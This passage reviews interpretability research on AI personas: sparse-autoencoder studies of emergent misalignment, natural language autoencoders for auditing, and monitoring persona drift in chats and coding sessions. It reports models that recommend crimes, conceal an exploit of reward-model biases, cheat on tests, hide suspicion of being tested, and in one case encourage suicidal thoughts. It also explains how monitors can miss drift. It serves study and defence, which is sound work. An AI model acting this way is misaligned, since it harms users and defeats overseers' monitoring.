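Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared part. They compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model: answering as the default assistant, playing one of four personas (Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or Poppy, a dog), and writing stories about its own characters. The team made the 42,500 samples highly emotional, assuming that strong feelings make differences between speakers easier to see.

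The researchers recorded which latents were active at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept latents that fired often, distinguished between the settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering, and for most of them they also checked that rewording the prompt made no difference. This cut tens of thousands of latents to 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22, out of 34 layers. They counted a latent as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. The overlaps were:

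| Latents present in both | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Fifteen latents made other speakers more like the assistant when the researchers steered with them. Some made a persona keep offering help, and others made it describe itself as an AI. One latent, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four personas, including the dog. On average, latents for the assistant's behavioural traits fired in 82% of assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. With one exception, latents for the assistant's traits and identity fired in at most 2.2% of story samples.

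Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds to it, whereas a story character lacks this core. The personas diverge in later layers, as latents for tone and subject matter appear. The assistant and all four personas share 24 latents at layer 9 but 9 at layer 22.

A control with random directions supports the steering results but also shows that the consistency test was lenient. Of 50 random directions at each of the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 passed the test, but none made a speaker more like the assistant. The main pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B with independently trained sparse autoencoders. At three comparable depths, the assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 latents with role-play, and 0, 2 and 4 with stories.

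The comparison with stories is less clean than it appears, because the role-play personas are talking to a user and the story characters are not. The user often brings up something upsetting, and comforting them is a natural reply for a teacher or a friendly dog. Part of the supposed core may therefore come from being in a conversation, and the Llama replication doesn't rule this out because it reused the same design. All four personas are also harmless, and one hostile to the user would be a harder test of whether the assistant's traits persist.

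Danilov and colleagues also identify what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which role-play and stories share and the assistant normally lacks. In Gemma, they tie it to two latents at layer 9. One fired in 7.7% of assistant samples, but in more than 90% of samples for every persona and in all the stories that users requested. The other fired in 4.3% of assistant samples and in nearly all samples for three of the personas, but in only 45% for Jane, whose style is closest to the assistant's. When the researchers subtracted these latents, the model sounded like an assistant attempting to play a character. Subtracting a similar latent in Llama turned an elven archivist honoured to serve in hallowed halls into "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval".

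These latents sometimes become active when nobody has asked for a character. In Gemma, the second latent fired in up to 23% of samples where the user expressed stress and 16% where the user expressed anger, and some of the replies included stage directions. Llama's latent never fired on the first turn, but over twelve simulated emotional conversations its average activation rose to the role-play level by the fourth turn. Danilov and colleagues think this is related to the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis. But an active latent does not always lead to odd behaviour, since in three of the twelve conversations Llama kept repeating safety refusals.

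## Finding persona features without naming the trait in advance

Researchers have to name a trait before they can extract its vector, and they need a list of roles to map a model's characters. Both methods are therefore unlikely to reveal a change nobody thought to look for. Two other tools start from the activations. Sparse autoencoders, which Danilov and colleagues used to study role-play, break activations into learned parts that researchers label afterwards. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation directly into text.

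### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation **h** into a long list of numbers, one for each latent in the dictionary, and sets all but the largest *k* to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number $z_i$ by that latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Leaving out constant offsets,

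$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W\mathbf{h}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts *W* and the directions to minimize the squared error $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$ over a very large number of tokens. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the directions should represent.

The limit on active latents affects which directions the network learns. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and many activations lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The decoder needs two latents, with values 3 and 4, to rebuild (3, 4) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8), one latent with a value of 5 is enough. Training therefore favours (0.6, 0.8) when *k* is 1. Researchers hope that these recurring directions correspond to meaningful concepts.

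In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at each token. They used the base model because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. But if fine-tuning created a new concept, the autoencoder would have no latent to describe it in the fine-tuned model.

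### Bad advice and the latents it strengthens

OpenAI ran its study to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Many of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. A ninth dataset contained secure and insecure code.

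Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the datasets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Wang and colleagues define misalignment as showing malicious intent toward people or promoting illegal or unethical acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

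Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer to imitate, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The terms "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

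To find that representation, the researchers compared GPT-4o with its fine-tuned versions, a method known as model diffing:

1. Run both models on the same 44 open-ended questions, average each latent's activation over all the tokens, and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these latents. Keep the ones that produce the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and check that subtracting them reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
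4. Read the texts that activate each remaining latent most strongly, and only then give it a label.

Ten latents remained after the third step. Several activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The latent with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" latent, had ranked tenth by increase.

### Is it really a toxic persona?

In pre-training text, this latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a captured German pilot boasting about firing on a crowd. In real chats, it activates on passages that users flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). The words most closely aligned with its direction include "killing" and "assault". When the researchers added the direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model answered like a comic-book villain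 and wished for power over everyone's lives.

The evidence so far would also fit a latent for toxic content in general. The best evidence that the latent represents a persona comes from comparing jailbreaks. Some tell the model to become an unrestricted character, while others ask for harmful material under a pretext such as historical research. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the latent more than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time, and more than an ordinary prompt 96% of the time.

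The label "toxic persona" doesn't cover everything the bad training did. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, even though most of the datasets had taught factual errors. Steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways from one another, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

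The evidence that the toxic persona direction causes misalignment is stronger than the evidence that its name is accurate. Adding the direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI concedes that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", since some steered answers were incoherent or ended abruptly.

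Wang and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the latent would by itself help a model fit the bad data. Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o raised the probability it assigned to the answers in every dataset of incorrect advice, and lowered it for the answers in almost every dataset of correct advice. The persona selection model would predict this result.

The latent's increase perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nine of the misaligned models had been used in the ranking that identified the latent. Two other results are stronger evidence. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the latent rose with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o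 trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero for misalignment but had become more deceptive.

The researchers didn't have to name a toxic persona in advance, but they did have to know what misbehaviour they were looking for, because they chose the 44 questions to elicit it and needed a grader that could recognise it. To see how much depended on this, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone could read through 100 latents by hand, but would still need a way to test which ones mattered.

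### Repair, and the latents that fall

Undoing the misalignment took little data. Wang and colleagues took the model misaligned by insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score was about zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 training steps of four examples each.

Recovery was slower on a broader set of tests, and some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and the activation of its toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour more than they reverse the original training.

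OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the latents whose activation fell most during bad-advice training. Many of them relate to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, responds to explanatory, consumer-oriented web pages and is the most active latent at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding its direction to the misaligned models' activations brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every model, whereas the other latents that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

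Subtracting many of these latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. By contrast, adding the toxic persona latent makes the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces the misalignment. OpenAI concludes that misaligned personas cause the bad behaviour while the assistant latents protect against it. When the assistant persona latent was subtracted from GPT-4o, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Lu and colleagues saw a similar theatrical style when they steered other models away from the assistant.

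OpenAI also speculates that training a model into any new persona suppresses the default one. Danilov and colleagues' role-play results are some evidence against this, since their personas kept many of the assistant's latents, but those personas came from prompts rather than training.

### The same search in four open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn ran a similar search in four models whose weights and sparse autoencoders are public (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained an aligned counterpart on good answers from the same field. Each model answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above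 50 for coherence.

The aligned counterparts gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers after harmful training, and the highest rate produced by steering an aligned model with a single latent while keeping incoherence at 10% or less.

| Model | Misaligned after harmful training | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Highest rate under steering |
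|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Gemma 3's strongest latent closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Gemma 2 fits the idea of one evil character less well, because its three strongest latents produced different kinds of bad answers to the same question: megalomania, moralising about gender, and calls to join a collective struggle.

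Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting Gemma 2's latent for megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment to below 1% in all three fields. Harmful training had weakened some Llama latents, including one for statements about the assistant's role. Adding that latent cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, which agrees with OpenAI's finding about assistant latents. However, the latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it.

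OpenAI compared each fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o, while Vetter and colleagues at Bonn compared it with the aligned twin, so that changes due only to training on medicine or law would cancel out. The two teams also selected latents differently. OpenAI steered with 1,000 latents and kept those that worked. The Bonn team took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, read their automatically written labels, and picked around 30 per model that seemed relevant. A full search would have been slow, because testing one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3.

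Choosing by label brings back some of the problem the method was meant to avoid. Vetter and colleagues prioritized jailbreaks, toxicity, deception and sarcasm, partly because earlier studies had found them, and could have missed a relevant latent with an innocent-looking label. The labels were still informative, though. As a control, the team steered each model with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200, and the best rates for these averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. The figures cover three models but not Gemma 3, which produced the most striking result. How much a latent had risen did not predict how well it steered.

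### Tracing the latents to web pages

If these latents existed before the harmful training, they must have come from pre-training text. The four models' training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, as a stand-in. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activation. The top thousand documents for each latent often featured fictional villains, coercion and domination, or a mocking tone on almost any subject. Many came from opinion blogs and fan sites. These rankings indicate what kind of text activates the latents, but not which documents created them.

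The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents, after pairing the text with invented user questions and removing web clutter without changing the meaning. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent, when it was trained instead on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0% under the same settings. Across the two Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected documents (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 3.5). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats repeated answers from a single training run as independent.

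Subject matter therefore contributes to the effect, but so does something about the synthetic pairs, possibly their question-and-answer format or the way language models write. The experiment does not separate these two. OpenAI's results also suggest that synthetic data matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code and poor answers written by people. After excluding incoherent models, they found less than 1% misalignment and little activity in the toxic persona latent. So ordinary human mistakes may be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than the synthetic datasets suggest.

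### Turning activations into text

A latent still needs a label, and someone has to work that out from examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

- The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
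- The *activation reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.

If *z* is the text and *R* the reconstructor, training minimises the average of $\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|^2$. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the smaller the error is. To report quality, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

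$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\text{average error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average error of always guessing the mean activation}}.$$

If guessing the mean leaves an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction leaves 0.3, the score is 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both modules first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of it. This training brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

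One practical success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the foreign language well before the model used it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

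The researchers can also edit a text, run both versions through the reconstructor and steer the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Steering with the difference from changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd answers much more common. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

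### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. The model had been trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind this behaviour.

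Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

These are low success rates on a single artificial model, and the result depended on the layer. Outputs from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The tool also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When the pre-training text was the only training data agents could search, they often found the invented research almost at once and gained nothing from the tool. The tool did raise their success rate when they could also search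 the later training data.

Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. The texts showed such signs in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The measure changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested. They caution that the measure is suited to comparing conditions, not to estimating how strong the model's suspicion is.

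### Good reconstruction, false explanations

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not the text is true. A false statement works if it reliably accompanies a certain kind of activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by using false statements written by Claude, instead of Claude's best guesses, in the first stage of training.

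| First-stage text | Variance explained at the end | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning lowered the normal version's share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%, but it did remove useless material. When Claude ended every explanation with a demand to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

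A likely reason is that a small part of the text provides most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when asked to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder whose first stage used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The false claims may also be close enough to the subject for the reconstructor to learn from them.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the version for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. But it explained less of the variance (0.61) than the Qwen versions, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to truthfulness across models as well.

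Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer's explanations carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the score, which suggests that they did not. But a false statement keeps its meaning when translated, so this test cannot show that the explanations are true. On average, deleting true claims lowered the score more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. The researchers advise readers to trust broad themes, especially ones that recur across several tokens. They based that advice on claims about the passage, which they could check against the text, but auditors care about claims about the model's own reasoning, which cannot be checked that way.

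### How they compare with trait vectors

A contrastive trait vector takes far less compute to make than the other two. It requires between a hundred and a few thousand answers from the model, and monitoring with it then takes one projection per token. Training a sparse autoencoder requires an enormous amount of text, but the same dictionary can be reused for many later questions, and researchers have released ready-made ones for several open-weight models. Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute both to train and to use. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

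The order is roughly reversed for coverage, the range of features each method can find. A trait vector misses anything its designer did not ask about. A sparse autoencoder can reveal unexpected features, such as the sarcasm latents, but only if its dictionary has a latent for them. Text is more flexible and could in principle describe information that the model does not store as a direction. However, a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model cannot describe.

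A wrong label can arise at a different point in each method. With a trait vector, researchers choose the label first, and the vector may capture something else that differed between the prompts. One risk-taking vector, for example, partly meant "choose a large number". A latent is a fixed direction that researchers label afterwards, so they can test the label on new text and correct it without changing the measurement. A natural language autoencoder does not separate the measurement from the label. Its verbalizer is a language model that can add its own inferences, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence.

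For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the texts to suggest explanations, then test those explanations with other methods. In one audit, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A sparse autoencoder analysis supported this by finding that a latent for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the question.

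## Monitoring a model for persona drift

A model drifts when it moves away from the default assistant persona during a conversation. Software can monitor for drift by computing a projection for every answer while the model is in use and raising an alarm when the projection leaves its normal range. It is harder to find out how often the alarm is wrong.

### Building a monitor

Which direction to monitor depends on what the developer is worried about. A developer worried about flattery can use a trait vector for sycophancy. The Assistant Axis, which points from the average role toward the default assistant, tracks departures from the assistant in general, but a low projection onto it doesn't show which character the model has adopted.

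The developer then needs to find the projection's normal range by running the model on a large sample of ordinary conversations that resemble real use, averaging the projection over the tokens of each answer, and recording the results. Lu and colleagues collected projections for 912,000 answers to calibrate activation capping, which stops the projection from falling too low. Those answers came from the default assistant and hundreds of other characters, so they would make a poor baseline for an alarm.

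If the normal projections are roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, about 1% of them fall below 10.7, so an alarm at that threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer. Over a conversation of 15 answers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.99^{15}$, or about 14%, if the answers were independent. Answers within a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower and is better measured on whole conversations.

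Estimating how often a monitor misses drift requires examples of real drift. People or an LLM judge should label these from the text alone, because a monitor will score well on examples that its own projection helped select. The test also needs many examples, since a monitor that catches all 50 drifted answers could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6%.

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when drift is rare. If a share *p* of answers have drifted, the monitor catches a share *d* of those, and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

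$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose that 1,000 of a million answers have drifted. A monitor that flags 70% of drifted answers and 1% of the rest raises 700 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 6.5% of its alarms are real. A stricter threshold might flag 40% of drifted answers and 0.1% of the rest. Then 29% of alarms are real, but the monitor misses 600 drifted answers instead of 300. The looser threshold may be better if an alarm only triggers a quick check by another model, but probably not if it ends the user's conversation.

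### Drift in simulated conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether projections onto the Assistant Axis move during conversations in which the user isn't trying to jailbreak the model. The conversations covered four domains, which were coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussion of AI. In each domain, they invented five users and used Kimi K2 to generate 20 topics per user, for a total of 100 conversations. A frontier model played the user for up to 15 turns, and the model under test had no system prompt. Someone read every transcript to check that it sounded natural.

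All three mapped models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI.

The simulated user might have caused some of the drift. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and found that the models pulled each other toward their own habits, some much more strongly than others. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as users, and found the same pattern with each. Real people may still behave differently from all three. The averages for later turns also include only the conversations that lasted that long, so the end of a drift curve may cover a different set of conversations than the start.

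To find out what moves the model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict where the next answer would fall. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the answer's position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous answer. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

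Technical questions and requests for a checklist or edits to a draft kept the model close to the assistant persona. It moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, disclosed something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or demanded accounts of inner experience, such as "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

If this conclusion is right, drift is more a response to the current topic than a gradual change, and the assistant persona should return when the user goes back to asking about spreadsheets. But the regression pooled all four domains, and a message also contains clues about the kind of conversation it comes from. A cleaner test would put the same message after different conversation histories.

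### Does drift lead to harm?

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant persona leads to harmful answers. They gave the model one of 275 roles and one of ten harmless questions, which made 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the model's first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

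Squaring those correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. First answers near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones. A normal projection is therefore fairly reassuring, but a low one is ambiguous because it could come from a harmless role or a harmful one.

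The roles in this experiment came from explicit instructions, so we can't use the correlation to estimate how often therapy-like conversations that drift end in harm. Such harm did occur in one simulated conversation with a distressed user, in which Llama's projection fell and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

### Drift in real coding sessions

Coding was one of the stable domains in the simulated conversations, but *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from 57 real coding sessions. The sessions came from 29 donors who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, tools in which a model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. They ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

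The researchers copied the model's context at some point in a session, added a question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The original session never contained the question, so one measurement could not affect the next. The main test had five questions about the model itself, including its favourite programming language and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without access to the preceding context. In a fresh chat, a model may answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may answer that it likes Python because the feedback is instant.

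A long context might change a model's answers whatever it contains. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. They then measured the drift gap:

$$\Delta = \text{average score after filler} - \text{average score after the session}.$$

They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, during which the agent took 9,643 steps. They measured all but one of the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen of the 23 lost at least 0.30 points. Some of the results were:

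| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A small gap can mean that a model sounded like an assistant in both conditions, as Llama did, or that it had little assistant style to lose, at least as the judge defined it. Opus 4.1 was the second case, scoring below 1 even after filler. A stated preference counts as drift on this scale, but a developer who wants a model with opinions might not consider it a fault.

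The change also affected some topics much more than others. Across six strongly affected models, the average gap was 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" and 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?". The models mostly kept describing themselves as AI systems but spoke more freely about tastes and feelings.

### How far to trust the size of the gap

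The filler control rules out length alone as the cause of the drift. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects, so the cause seems to be real coding content in general rather than the history of that particular session. Claude also wrote the assistant's side of the transcript, so the other companies' models may have just imitated Claude's turns. Ding and colleagues note that they have not tested whether all 23 models drift after sessions of their own.

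Disagreement between judge models is a bigger problem. In a check with other judges, the rank correlation between scores was 0.75, while agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges therefore agreed fairly well about which answers were more assistant-like, but less well about the exact scores, which determine a count such as 17 of 23. One model's gap was 0.30 and three others were between 0.25 and 0.28, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change the count.

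This problem grew when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but the five judges they compared disagreed on whether the gap was positive or negative. The ranking of models was more consistent across judges, all of whom put Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, close to zero for GPT-6, and in between for Fable 5.1.

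Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. The researchers counted six features of each answer, including hedges such as "as an AI", phrases such as "I prefer", and length. The main pattern in these counts matched the judge's scores, which is a useful check, although the word lists reflect the same idea of what an assistant sounds like. They also asked the models for a single bash command (an instruction typed into a terminal) with no introduction or formatting. After the session, the four Anthropic models in the panel often broke this rule. Most other models followed it, but several wrote far longer answers than they had after filler.

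Drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into each session, and declined slightly after that. Compaction, in which the tool summarises older context to save space, did not return the model to normal. Across 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter.

The drift did not seem to make the models worse at coding. When they continued the same task, a real session helped them fill in their next tool call correctly, probably because it contained the relevant file paths and error messages.

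### Why the two studies differ

Lu and colleagues read activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question and scored the words of the answer. Both results could be right, because a coding request may keep the model close to the assistant persona regardless of the earlier context, while a question about its favourite language may let that context influence the answer more.

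The coding sessions also provide a cleaner test than the regression did. The last message is identical after the session and after the filler, yet the answers differ, so the latest message cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. Projecting these answers onto the Assistant Axis in an open-weight model would show whether the activations differ too. Ding and colleagues tried steering along one axis, but this did not recover the behavioural score, so the change they measured may not lie along that direction.

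Session length probably explains little, even though 15 turns is tiny next to thousands of agent steps. In the main tests, the models read a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole session, and longer contexts gave the same pattern. Drift also began early in the sessions. The content of the context is a more likely explanation, since it included real tool output and, for most models, replies written by another model.

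The choice of models explains part of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in simulated coding and had almost no gap after the real session. But Qwen 3 32B, which was also stable in simulated coding, showed the effect in all 57 real sessions.

### A one-off reminder

Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires no access to activations. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. In it, they reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, then gave an example of a bare bash command. Scores rose almost to the top of the scale for nearly all models, including those that had barely drifted.

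This test favors the reminder, which tells the model that it has no preferences just before a question about what it prefers. The bash test favors it too, because it resembles the bash example. On four other output formats, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona did just as well. Repeating the original instructions also raised scores on the personal questions to the same ceiling.

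The reminder may therefore make the model follow instructions more closely whether or not its persona has drifted. That could be enough for a product. But a higher score after the reminder does not show that the persona had drifted or that the reminder restored it.

### When the persona changes the measurement

Monitoring persona drift with a trait vector relies on the vector representing the same trait in every conversation. Researchers usually extract these vectors while the model is acting as the default assistant, then use them to detect departures from that state. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while the model was prompted to play other personas, and found that the vectors changed. The representation of assertiveness, for example, depended on the persona. The size of such differences corresponded to differences in how well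 probes worked and how steering affected behaviour. A monitor may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from the assistant persona, which is the change it is meant to detect.

Suppose sycophancy lies along (1, 0) in the default assistant but along (0.6, 0.8) in another persona. A monitor that projects activations onto (1, 0) would give a sycophantic answer from the default assistant a score of 5, but an equally sycophantic answer from the other persona a score of 3. If the alarm threshold is 4, the monitor misses the second answer.

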